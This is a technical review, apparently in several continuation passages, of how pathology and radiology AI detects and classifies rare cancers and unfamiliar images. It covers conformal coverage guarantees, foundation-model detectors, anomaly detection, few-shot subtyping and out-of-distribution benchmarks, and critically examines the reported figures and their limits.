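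LCNEC makes up 0.58% of lung cancers in the US registry, so a developer would need about 3,300 consecutive lung cancers to find the 19 cases required for a 95% guarantee, and about 17,000 to find the 99 required for a 99% guarantee. Olsson and colleagues calibrated their two labels separately, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. Under the rule above, their 99.9% target would require 999 of each, so they had too few to guarantee it.

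Nineteen cases give only a weak guarantee. The threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, so a single misdiagnosed slide could set it. The 95% figure is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might collect, and one set in 20 would give true coverage below about 85% (0.05^(1/19)).

Cases used for calibration also cannot be used for training. Ilié and colleagues trained their classifier on 20 LCNEC slides, and setting aside 19 for calibration would have left only one for training. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a developer with enough extra cases for calibration might do better to use them to improve the classifier.

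Some methods accept a weaker guarantee in return for smaller sets:

- **Grouping similar types.** *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes a method that calibrates classes together if their scores have similar distributions. A type with only two or three cases provides little evidence about which group it belongs in.
- **Blending two thresholds.** Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, set each label's threshold between the overall one and the one for its own class. They tested this on collections of plant and animal photographs with up to 8,142 classes.
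- **Guaranteeing the average across types.** *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) gives every class equal weight, however rare it is. Coverage for one class can still be low if it is high for the others.

### Types absent from calibration

None of these methods can guarantee coverage for a tumour that has no label. The software builds each set from the classifier's list of labels, so if that list lacks NUT carcinoma, coverage for NUT carcinomas is zero. In the earlier softmax example, the classifier gave a NUT carcinoma a 78.6% probability of being small cell carcinoma and less than 20% for each of the other two labels. With a 20% cut-off, the set contains only small cell carcinoma, which looks like a confident diagnosis.

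An empty set, in which no label reaches the cut-off, could in principle warn of an unfamiliar case. This cannot happen with three labels and a 20% cut-off, because the three probabilities add up to one and at least one of them must be 33% or more. Olsson and colleagues' system returned no empty sets for its 179 unusual biopsies.

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated a classifier for adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma to 95% coverage, then mixed in an equal number of slides of normal lung, for which the classifier had no label. Coverage fell to 47.7%, about half of 95%, as expected when half the slides cannot be labelled correctly.

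The team then added a score that detects unfamiliar slides and removed the slides it flagged before classifying the rest. With the threshold set to catch 98% of the normal slides, coverage rose to 93.1%, but this step also removed 13.1% of the cancers that the classifier had labels for. Rare cancers would probably be harder to remove than normal lung, because ZIO separated them from the known cancers less well than it separated non-cancerous tissue.

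## Finding rare cancers with few or no training examples

A classifier without a label for NUT carcinoma cannot identify the disease, but software might still detect that the tissue is abnormal. Detection requires only a yes-or-no answer, which a developer can train a system to give using other diseases. Identifying a tumour requires information about that particular tumour, from labelled slides, a written description or a list of its features, so a system can be good at detecting rare cancers but poor at identifying them.

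### Virchow, a cancer detector built on 1.5 million slides

In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) built a detector in two stages. They first trained a foundation model, Virchow, without diagnostic labels on 1,488,550 slides from 119,629 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The training used two versions of one network, a "student" and a "teacher". The student received altered tiles from the slides, some with parts hidden, and was trained to match the teacher's features. The teacher was a slowly updated average of the student's past versions.

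In the second stage, the team trained a smaller network to combine Virchow's features for all the tiles in a specimen into one probability of cancer. The labels recorded only whether the pathologist had reported cancer. The team tested the system on 6,142 specimens, about half of which other institutions had sent to the New York centre for consultation.

The detector had an AUC of 0.950 across all 16 cancer types and 0.937 across the seven the team classed as rare. Detectors built the same way on three smaller foundation models had overall AUCs of 0.907 to 0.940.

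The team defined rarity by organ. They used the National Cancer Institute's threshold of fewer than 15 new cases per 100,000 people a year in the United States, and their rare cancers were those of the liver, stomach, brain, ovary, cervix, testis and bone. They counted all lung cancer as common, including any LCNEC in the test set, and reported no results for any rare type of lung cancer.

The detector was also weaker on some rare cancers than their average suggests, with an AUC of 0.875 for cervical cancer and 0.841 for bone cancer. Cervix, testis, and head and neck tissue were absent from the training data of both stages, but this may not explain the cervical result, since bone was in the training data and did worse. False alarms may have contributed. When a pathologist reviewed the detector's errors on a separate set of slides, 53% of the false alarms were precancerous changes, and the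 cervix was one of the organs where these were most frequent.

About a fifth of the test specimens contained tissue absent from training, and the Virchow-based detector still did better than the other three on those tissues. Vorontsov and colleagues point out that cancers of different organs share many visible features. A detector trained only on other organs could therefore recognise cervical cancer.

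With the threshold set for 95% sensitivity, the detector's specificity was 72.5%, so it would wrongly flag more than a quarter of cancer-free specimens. (One figure caption reverses the two measures, but the main text and the methods both fix sensitivity at 95%.) In the error review, 45% of the missed cancers were on slides with only small areas of tumour. Another 26% were on slides with more tumour, and the pathologist could not explain why the detector missed them.

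### Lymphomas and other rare variants

Most of the cancers in the detector's training labels were carcinomas, which start in the cells that line organs and glands. Lymphomas start in immune cells and usually look quite different. Vorontsov and colleagues report that the detector could find lymphomas in lymph nodes and prostate tissue, although they had not trained it on them. It did better than a commercial product for lymph nodes on two of four lymphoma types.

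That product was a weak comparison because its maker had designed it to find breast cancer that has spread. Virchow's unlabelled training slides also included lymph nodes, so some may have shown lymphomas. If so, the result shows that a detector can find lymphomas without lymphoma labels, but it may still need lymphoma images in its training data.

The detector also outperformed a commercial breast product on several rare forms of breast cancer. Vorontsov and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have less statistical power than their main tests. The supplement to *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* gives the number of cases. The last column below uses the earlier formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), to show how high the true miss rate could be even if a detector had found every case.

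| Cancer | Cases in the test | Highest plausible miss rate after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma | 26 | 11% |
| Follicular lymphoma (in lymph nodes) | 13 | 21% |
| Metaplastic breast carcinoma, spindle cell | 10 | 26% |
| Secretory breast carcinoma | 5 | 45% |
| Hodgkin's lymphoma | 2 | 78% |

The comparison with commercial products is better evidence that broad training reduces the need for labelled data. On ordinary prostate biopsies, the Virchow-based detector had an AUC of 0.980, against 0.995 for Paige Prostate. Paige Prostate's training used 66,713 labelled tissue blocks, while the detector's labelled training data included only 2,829 groups of prostate slides. Broad training made up for most of the shortfall in labels, though the specialised product was still significantly better.

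Paige, the New York company that makes the three products in the comparison, also developed Virchow. Several of the study's authors worked there, and others worked at Microsoft Research, which Paige describes as its collaborator. Paige holds an exclusive licence to the hospital's slides, so outside researchers need permission from both Paige and the hospital to repeat the tests on those slides. They can test Virchow on their own slides, as Chai and colleagues did with soft-tissue tumours.

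### Learning what common tissue looks like

Virchow's detector was trained on examples of cancer. An anomaly detector instead learns what common findings look like and flags anything that differs from them, so it needs no examples of the diseases it is meant to find.

*AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) applied anomaly detection to stomach and colon biopsies. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, ten common findings, such as normal tissue, chronic gastritis and harmless polyps, made up about 90% of these biopsies. The other 10% covered 56 diseases, including many cancers. The team collected 1,973 slides of common findings and 200 of uncommon ones, 100 from each organ.

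Their best method, called outlier exposure, trains a network to separate common tissue from unrelated tissue. For the stomach, it works as follows:

1. Cut slides of common stomach findings into small patches and label them "normal".
2. Cut slides of other tissue, such as colon, small intestine, kidney, liver and lung, into patches and label them "anomalous". Remove any that look too much like the normal patches, since organs share tissues such as muscle.
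3. Train a network to tell the two groups apart.
4. Run the network on a new stomach biopsy. The probability it gives to "anomalous" is the patch's anomaly score.
5. Average the scores of the highest-scoring 10% of patches to get a score for the slide.

The stomach slides used for training include no uncommon diseases. The method relies on the unrelated tissue being similar enough to stomach tissue to make the task hard, so that the network has to learn the fine detail of common stomach tissue. A tumour that lacks this detail should get a high score.

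Dippel and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the unrelated images:

| Unrelated images used in training | AUC, stomach | AUC, colon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.752 | 0.522 |
| Public slides of cancers from other organs | 0.888 | 0.827 |
| The hospital's own slides of other tissues | 0.944 | 0.915 |

A network can tell photographs from microscope slides without learning anything about the colon, and the detector trained on that task did barely better than guessing. The public slides came from other laboratories, so the network could have used differences in stain to tell them from the hospital's slides, much as foundation models can recognise which hospital a slide came from. Using the hospital's own slides removed most of that shortcut.

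In the main experiment, the AUC averaged 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon across five splits of the data. On slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner, it was 0.945 and 0.859. Performance levelled off at about 100 slides of common findings, so the method needs few of them.

### Whether an anomaly detector can find any disease

In gut biopsies, the detector built by Dippel and colleagues failed to recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface of the colon. It also gave low scores to two forms of colitis that are hard to see without special stains. These results contradict their claim that the method, by design, "can be expected to detect any pathological alteration" among the uncommon findings in these biopsies.

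The design does not guarantee this either. The network learns the features that distinguish stomach or colon from other tissue, and a disease can leave those features intact. For example, leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, often looks the same as normal muscle in a small patch. The leiomyomas in the study did get noticeably high scores, but Dippel and colleagues explain that muscle from deep biopsies tended to score slightly higher than the gut lining anyway. The detector would probably have given a similar score to a biopsy with a lot of healthy muscle.

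There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the detector will find any cancer in these organs. Cancers had the highest AUCs of all the disease groups, and they included lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread to the gut. However, 34 of the 60 stomach cancers and 23 of the 31 colon cancers were either too common and typical to help much in testing this claim or belonged to types with only a few slides.

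In the colon, 23 were ordinary adenocarcinomas. In the stomach, 21 were adenocarcinomas of two familiar types, and 13 came from types with one or two slides each.

The slides of other organs included both healthy and diseased tissue. If some showed breast or lung cancer, the network had already learned to classify similar tissue as anomalous, which would have helped it detect cancers that had spread to the stomach.

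Dippel and colleagues also estimated how many biopsies the detector could clear without a pathologist. When they set the threshold low enough to catch all 100 uncommon stomach slides, it cleared 36% of the common ones. For the colon it cleared only 4%, or 22% when they excluded pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis. In BIFOLD's *AI in medicine*, Frederick Klauschen, one of the study's leaders, puts the share at "around a quarter to a third of cases". The colon result roughly fits that range only when those two diseases are excluded.

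The team chose these thresholds after seeing the scores. A threshold that catches 100 out of 100 slides could still miss almost 3% of new slides with the same mix of diseases, and could miss more at a hospital with a different mix. A fairer test would set the threshold using slides from Berlin, then count how many it misses among slides from Munich.

Lung biopsies would be harder for this method. None of the ten common gut findings was a cancer, so the method only had to distinguish cancers from benign tissue. In a laboratory that diagnoses lung tumours, adenocarcinoma is a common finding, so the method would have to distinguish LCNEC from other cancers. Kahya and colleagues' detector, ZIO, performed worse on that task than on non-cancerous lung tissue.

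### Naming a cancer from ten slides

A pathologist who knows that a slide shows cancer still has to identify the type. The Virchow-based detector might flag a NUT carcinoma as cancer, but the flag would give the pathologist no particular reason to order the NUT stain.

In *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to classify rare cancers using one, five or ten training slides of each type. Their method, PathPT, starts from a vision-language model that can compare a tile, a small section of a slide, with a written description of a tumour. The model gives each tile a provisional label, and PathPT keeps the tiles labelled either as normal or as the slide's known diagnosis, so one labelled slide can supply many labelled tiles. PathPT uses these tiles to train a small network and to adjust the descriptions,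 which it stores as numbers.

Researchers tested PathPT on 56 subtypes of rare cancer, none of them lung cancers. On 30 types of brain tumour, with ten training slides of each, the best version reached a balanced accuracy, which weights each type equally, of 68%. The same vision-language model reached 41% without any training slides, and random guessing would give about 3%. Averaged across types, the best version still misidentified about a third of the tumours.

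On four groups of childhood cancers, each with three to five subtypes, the best balanced accuracy was 44% with one training slide per subtype, 54% with five and 55% with ten. Some subtypes had no more than about five different training slides, so the ten-slide test reused slides and added little information. With ten slides, PathPT had no clear advantage over older methods.

PathPT's performance also depends on the model it starts from. For brain tumours, it beat the older methods only when it used the KEEP model. With three other models, it did worse than the older methods, probably because the provisional tile labels were poor. PathPT may therefore help little when the starting model cannot already partly recognise a rare tumour.

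The nearest lung equivalent is Ilié and colleagues' classifier, which learned to separate LCNEC from two related tumours using only 20 slides of each. Its accuracy was high, but it chose between three diagnoses instead of 30, so the result doesn't show how many slides a classifier would need to pick out LCNEC among all the tumours that reach a laboratory.

Another approach is to retrieve past cases for comparison and leave the diagnosis to the pathologist. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a search engine that uses foundation-model features to find similar slides in an archive of 137 cases of 12 tumour types. It needs no training for the task, but the archive must contain a correctly diagnosed case of the same tumour type.

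### Diagnosing an unseen disease from its findings

Radiologists can sometimes recognise a disease they have rarely encountered, because its textbook description combines signs they know from other diseases. In *Diagnosis by Composition*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies this method to liver CT scans. Radiologists on the team listed 40 visible findings and used published guidelines to define each disease by two to five of them. Hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer, is defined by four: low density before contrast dye, brightness soon after the dye arrives, fading later, and a bright capsule around the tumour.

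The system estimates the probability of each finding at every point in the scan. It then combines the probabilities *a*₁, *a*₂, … of the required findings with a formula called a soft minimum:

disease score = (*a*₁ × *w*₁ + *a*₂ × *w*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …), where *w* = *e*^(−10*a*)

The weight *w* is much larger for a low probability than for a high one, so one missing finding lowers the score sharply. If three findings have a probability of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.2, the score is about 0.20, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.73. The disease's score for the whole scan is the highest score at any point in it.

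A radiologist can add a disease just by listing its findings. Hou and colleagues tested this with six diseases. For each one, they removed every scan that showed it and trained a new model on the rest. They compared the system with one that used the same network but matched images to disease names instead of findings.

| Withheld disease | AUC, using findings | AUC, using disease names | Sensitivity at 95% specificity, using findings |
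|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 0.834 | 0.691 | 7% |
| Intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma (bile duct cancer) | 0.932 | 0.828 | 58% |
| Metastasis | 0.846 | 0.765 | 29% |
| Haemangioma (benign) | 0.839 | 0.776 | 24% |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia (benign) | 0.801 | 0.532 | 20% |
| Cyst | 0.809 | 0.689 | 26% |

Using findings gave a higher AUC for all six diseases. The test was demanding because each withheld disease required at least one finding that no other disease required, and the system had to recognise that finding from the similarity of its name to the names of others. But at a threshold that kept false alarms to 5%, the system found more than a third of the cases for only one of the six diseases, and it found only 7% of the hepatocellular carcinomas. It could help a radiologist who is already considering a diagnosis, but it would miss most cases if used alone at that threshold.

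Hou and colleagues also tested the system on two rare diseases that their list of findings was not designed to cover. The AUC was 0.890 for liver abscess and 0.829 for hepatoblastoma, a childhood cancer. They compared these scans only with scans that showed no liver lesion, so the results show that the system can detect the diseases but not that it can tell them from other lesions. On a public collection of scans from elsewhere, the average AUC was 0.639 for diseases withheld from training and only 0.743 when those diseases were included.

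The definitions cover typical cases. A tumour that lacks one required finding gets a low score, so the method could miss unusual forms of a disease it can otherwise diagnose. Hou and colleagues suggest richer rules for such cases. The method also works only for diseases that visible findings can define. A carcinoid can look like other lung cancers on CT, and NUT carcinoma is defined by a gene rearrangement, so a list of findings might suggest either diagnosis but could not confirm it.

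### Broad training and separate tests

Healthcare IT News' *New AI foundation model can detect rare cancers* reports Paige's view that AI can now detect cancers it was not trained on. On this view, developers should collect as many kinds of tissue as possible so that the model learns features that rare cancers share with common ones. Vorontsov and colleagues found that detection improved with the size of the foundation model, and they expect more varied data to help with rare features. But they compared only four models, which also differed in other ways, and the benefit of adding tiles seemed to be shrinking.

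There is evidence that AI can detect cancers with few or no training examples, but much weaker evidence that it can identify their type. In two studies with quite different methods, detectors worked on organs and tumours for which they had no labels. When identifying types of brain tumour, even the best few-shot system was wrong about a third of the time.

Broadly trained models still need testing on each type, because performance on one type is hard to predict from performance on others. Virchow had a lower AUC on bone cancer, which was in its training data, than on cervical cancer, which was not. Among the withheld liver diseases, the AUC ranged from 0.801 to 0.932, and an average would not show which diseases were at the low end.

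However, testing every cancer type separately is often impossible. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 5% of NUT carcinomas would take at least 59 cases, and few hospitals have that many. Vorontsov and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide which biopsies a pathologist reads first. A good overall AUC may be enough for that, because the pathologist still reads every slide and a miss only delays the diagnosis. If a hospital wants the software to clear slides that nobody will read, it needs evidence that the software detects the rare cancers that could be among them.

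## Benchmarks of detectors for out-of-distribution images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors reuse the outputs or features of a trained classifier, so a hospital can add one without retraining the model. They score one image at a time, whereas drift monitoring looks for a change in the whole stream of patients.

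### Four ways to score an image

One of the earliest detectors flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this probability tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones.

In the earlier softmax example, however, the raw scores 2, 0.5 and −1 gave the same highest probability as −3, −4.5 and −6.

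Energy uses the raw scores before softmax:

energy = −*T* × log(e^(score 1 ÷ *T*) + e^(score 2 ÷ *T*) + …)

*T* is a constant, often set to 1. Familiar images tend to have low energy because at least one raw score is high. The first set of scores above has an energy of −2.24 and the second has an energy of 2.76, so energy can distinguish the two slides, while the highest probability cannot.

Mahalanobis distance uses the classifier's features instead of its outputs:

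distance = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

Here *z* is the image's list of features, *μ* is the average list for one class of training images, and *Σ* describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The detector uses the distance to the closest class. If the features vary independently, the formula measures each one in standard deviations. A difference of 5 then counts as five standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but as half a standard deviation for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

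The nearest-case score is the distance from the image's features to those of its *k*-th closest training image:

distance = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The software first scales every feature vector to the same length. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average. But a rare tumour with only a few training slides has few close neighbours, so the detector might flag it even if the classifier has a label for it.

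### Near-OOD, far-OOD and false alarms

Near-OOD images resemble the training images in content or style, and far-OOD images usually differ in both. Researchers use different criteria to separate the two. Kahya and colleagues count breast adenocarcinoma as near-OOD for a lung classifier because it looks much like lung adenocarcinoma under the microscope. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured the distance between collections of everyday photographs and grouped them into near, mid and far. One collection was mid-distance for some classifiers and far for another, so the category depends on both the training data and the unfamiliar images.

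Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, counting unfamiliar images as the positive cases. Many also report its false-alarm rate (FPR@95), the share of familiar images it flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Some papers use the same name for a different measure. Kahya and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar slides, then report the share of unfamiliar slides that the detector also accepts. A hospital can set a threshold this way without having any unfamiliar slides.

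A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. If a laboratory processes 10,000 slides, of which 100 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar slides and falsely flags 20% of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 7,920 | 7,925 |
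| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the 2,075 flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%. The detector still provides information, since only about one in 1,600 unflagged slides is unfamiliar, compared with one in 100 overall. Whether that information justifies 2,075 flags depends on the follow-up each flag requires, since a second look by a pathologist is much less burdensome than another biopsy.

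Benchmarks often have the opposite mix, with more unfamiliar images than familiar ones. In the tumour benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), an average unfamiliar test set has about 24 times as many images as the familiar one. With that mix, more than 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. AUC and FPR@95 do not depend on the mix, so neither shows how many false alarms a laboratory should expect.

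### OpenMIBOOD

OpenMIBOOD contains 14 datasets arranged in three benchmarks. Each starts from a classifier trained on one kind of image:

- **Tumour tissue.** The classifier sorts small image patches into dividing cells, cells that look like dividing cells, and other tissue. The near-OOD images show six other cancers, some of them from dogs. The far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells with different stains.
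- **Gallbladder surgery.** The classifier names the instrument in a video frame. The near-OOD frames show other instruments or operations, including robotic surgery on pigs, and the far-OOD frames show bowel polyps and eye surgery.
- **Brain MRI.** The classifier separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. The near-OOD scans show strokes or brain tumours, or are CT scans, and the far-OOD scans show the heart or abdomen.

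Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors, all of which are added to a classifier after training. The table gives AUCs for the four scores described above and for a version of Mahalanobis distance that combines features from every layer of the network.

| Score | Tumours, near-OOD | Tumours, far-OOD | Surgery, near-OOD | Brain, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.559 | 0.809 | 0.502 | 0.535 |
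| Energy | 0.569 | 0.845 | 0.402 | 0.494 |
| Nearest training cases | 0.616 | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.632 | 0.909 | 0.765 | 0.962 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.995 |

The highest class probability was little better than guessing at detecting near-OOD images. The energy detector had an AUC below 0.5 on the surgery frames, which means it tended to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. The surgery classifier's average probability was 79% when it predicted "grasper" on familiar frames, and 94% on frames of robotic instruments absent from its training data.

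The all-layer version had the highest average, but mostly because it detects differences in equipment. Five of the seven near-OOD tumour sets came from other scanners or laboratories, and its AUC on each was about 0.99 or higher. The other two shared the training images' institute, scanner and staining protocol, and differed only in the type of cancer. They appear to be neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma, judging by the order in which Gutbrod and colleagues list the cancers. On these two sets, the AUC was 0.715 and 0.738, and catching 95% of the images would also flag 84% and 87% of images like those used in training. The same detector had AUCs of 0.986 and 0.998 on images of the original cancer from two other scanners.

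A laboratory will stain and scan its first NUT carcinoma in the usual way, so the two weak results are more relevant to rare tumours than the average is. *CLASP* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, still reports this benchmark as an unweighted average over the seven near-OOD sets. An average of 0.918 can hide two sets below 0.74, just as overall sensitivity can hide failure on a rare type.

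The results may also be optimistic, because a hospital cannot tune a detector on images of a disease it has not anticipated. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on held-back images from the same near-OOD datasets, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also uses the unfamiliar images supplied for tuning.

### Rankings on medical images and everyday photographs

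Gutbrod and colleagues compared their rankings of detectors on medical images with rankings on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Detectors that use features tended to do better on medical images, while those that use probabilities or raw scores did better on photographs. ViM, which combines features and raw scores, came closest to working well on both, with an average AUC of 0.81 on near-OOD medical images and 0.72 on ImageNet. A developer who picked the top detector on a photograph benchmark would therefore probably choose a poor one for medical images.

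Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and that medical classifiers have fewer classes, so each class may form a tighter group in the features. They leave this explanation for future research.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that even among photographs, the best detector depended on the type of network, its training and the size of the shift. They also cite a medical benchmark in which no score beat the highest class probability across all sources of failure, contrary to the OpenMIBOOD results.

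One proposed method shortlists detectors using measurements of the trained network's features, without needing any unfamiliar images. On a type of network not used to develop the method, its shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single choice did. However, this figure assumes that the best detector on each shortlist is used, and a hospital would not know which one that was.

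### Ink, colour charts and darkened hearts

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that artefacts were usually easier to detect when they resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This is an exception to the common assumption that an unfamiliar image is harder to detect the more it resembles the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

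In the main experiment, the Oxford team trained classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink marks or colour charts. The AUC for Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to skin lesions, than for black ink. No detector had an AUC above 0.75 for green, purple or black ink, which are unlike lesions in colour.

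Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in other ways, so the team ran two controls:

1. **Recoloured charts.** They changed the colour of the charts and left the rest of the photograph alone. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.967 to 0.938. When they gave charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion, it rose from 0.954 to 0.961.
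2. **Darkened hearts.** They trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. The detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, and the detector found dark squares more easily.

The second control is more convincing because the squares stayed the same and only the heart's appearance changed. But the effect was modest, at about 4–6% of the AUC.

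AUC fell more for detectors based on features than for those based on outputs, by an average of 7.1 versus 1.5 percentage points on the skin photographs. Anthony and colleagues trace the larger drop to how these detectors weigh features. Colour changes mostly affected features that already varied a lot among the training images, and Mahalanobis distance gives those features little weight. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap. Varying the colours of the training images helped some detectors and made others worse.

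The unfamiliar objects in this study were ink, colour charts and squares, along with ink on metal nuts and pills in two industrial collections. The experiments changed the colour or brightness of these artefacts, not the type of disease, so they do not show that a rare tumour is easy to detect because it resembles the tumours a classifier looks for.

### Tumours from other organs on whole slides

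Kahya and colleagues tested their detector, ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides, including the withheld lung cancers on which its AUC was 0.87. In their near-OOD tests, they kept the same two known lung cancers but used adenocarcinomas of the breast, colon and pancreas as the unfamiliar cases.

Across eight near-OOD sets, the version of ZIO that analyses a whole slide at once had AUCs of 0.951 to 0.988. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the lung cancers, it also accepted 6–27% of the tumours from other organs. A version that analyses small patches had AUCs of 0.812 to 0.965 and accepted 16–80% of those tumours.

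The near-OOD tumours were no harder to detect than the far-OOD ones. The whole-slide version of the detector had an average AUC of 0.968 for near-OOD tumours and 0.965 for far-OOD tumours, which included brain tumours and melanoma. Kahya and colleagues chose the categories by biological similarity, but the detector's features evidently did not match that ordering.

Many other detectors were also tested on four of the near-OOD sets, using the same slide features. The AUC averaged 0.79 for highest class probability, energy and nearest training cases, 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.97 for ZIO. Mahalanobis distance did well here too, although its AUC fell to 0.80 on the other lung cancers.

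Differences between laboratories probably don't explain the near-OOD results. The AUC for breast cancer was 0.951 when the breast and lung slides came from the same public collection, and 0.955 and 0.957 when they came from different collections. A single collection can include slides from several hospitals, so this check is weaker than OpenMIBOOD's comparison on one scanner.

Tumours from other organs are not rare diseases, but the team also tested ZIO on brain tumours that included many rare types. Seven rare types were the known classes, and the unfamiliar slides covered 118 other types from the same collection. ZIO's AUC was 0.926. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known tumours, it also accepted 28% of the unfamiliar ones. If a laboratory had 100 unfamiliar slides among 10,000, ZIO would flag 72 of them and 495 familiar slides, so about 13% of its flags would be correct.

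### When simple methods are enough

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests whether a detector needs a neural network. Researchers at VUNO, which sells software for analyzing photographs of the retina, wanted to keep other images out of such software. They trained a set of decision trees on 39 simple properties of each image, such as its brightness, texture and the roundness of its visible area, and compared the trees with a neural network on about 61,000 images.

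Both methods had an AUC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the decision trees were 99.9% accurate on the external test set. They took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 milliseconds for the network. The most useful properties were a round outline, dark corners and smooth texture.

The unfamiliar images included X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs and other kinds of retinal scan, but none tested whether the software could flag a rare eye disease. The training data also included many such images, so the software learned to separate kinds of image it had already seen. A photograph of a retina with a rare disease would still have a round outline and dark corners, so the filter would presumably accept it. The result supports using a simple filter to catch the wrong kind of image when a clinic submits one by mistake.

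### Why no detector can work for every shift

A detector normally learns only from familiar cases. Suppose a laboratory measures one feature of each tumour, and its training cases have values of 1, 2, 4 and 5. A new slide with a value of 3 could be an ordinary adenocarcinoma of a kind that the small training set lacked by chance, or it could be a rare tumour. Both fit the training data equally well, so no rule learned from those data can classify the slide correctly in both cases.

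Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if some method approaches the best possible performance as the number of familiar training cases grows, whatever the unfamiliar cases are. They prove that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap, and that it can remain unlearnable even when the two do not overlap. They conclude that researchers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

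*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the second result. Keeping the two groups separate is not enough without further assumptions, even if the developer can collect as many familiar cases as needed and choose any rule.

Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar case is known to be more than a distance *τ* from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any case within *τ* of a training case and flag everything else. This rule, which closely resembles the nearest-case score, never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as training cases fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if the familiar region has a known maximum size, a developer can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough.

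Detectors may still work in practice despite the theorems, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real images may have helpful properties that the general case lacks. But the gap assumption is most plausible for far-OOD images, such as an X-ray sent to retinal software. There is little reason to assume a gap between large cell neuroendocrine carcinoma (LCNEC) and small cell carcinoma, since some tumours contain both.

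### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some errors are unavoidable because detectors don't test whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Detectors that use features test whether the features are unusual, and detectors that use outputs test whether the classifier is unsure. For example, a classifier trained to separate adenocarcinoma from squamous carcinoma may discard the information that makes a NUT carcinoma look different, and no distance calculated from the classifier's features could then recover it.

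A classifier can also label an unfamiliar image correctly. In OpenMIBOOD's tumour benchmark, melanoma images count as unfamiliar, but the classifier's label for dividing cells still applies to them. A detector gets credit for flagging such an image, even though it may only be flagging one that the classifier labelled correctly. Conversely, the classifier can mislabel a familiar type of tumour that does not look unusual.

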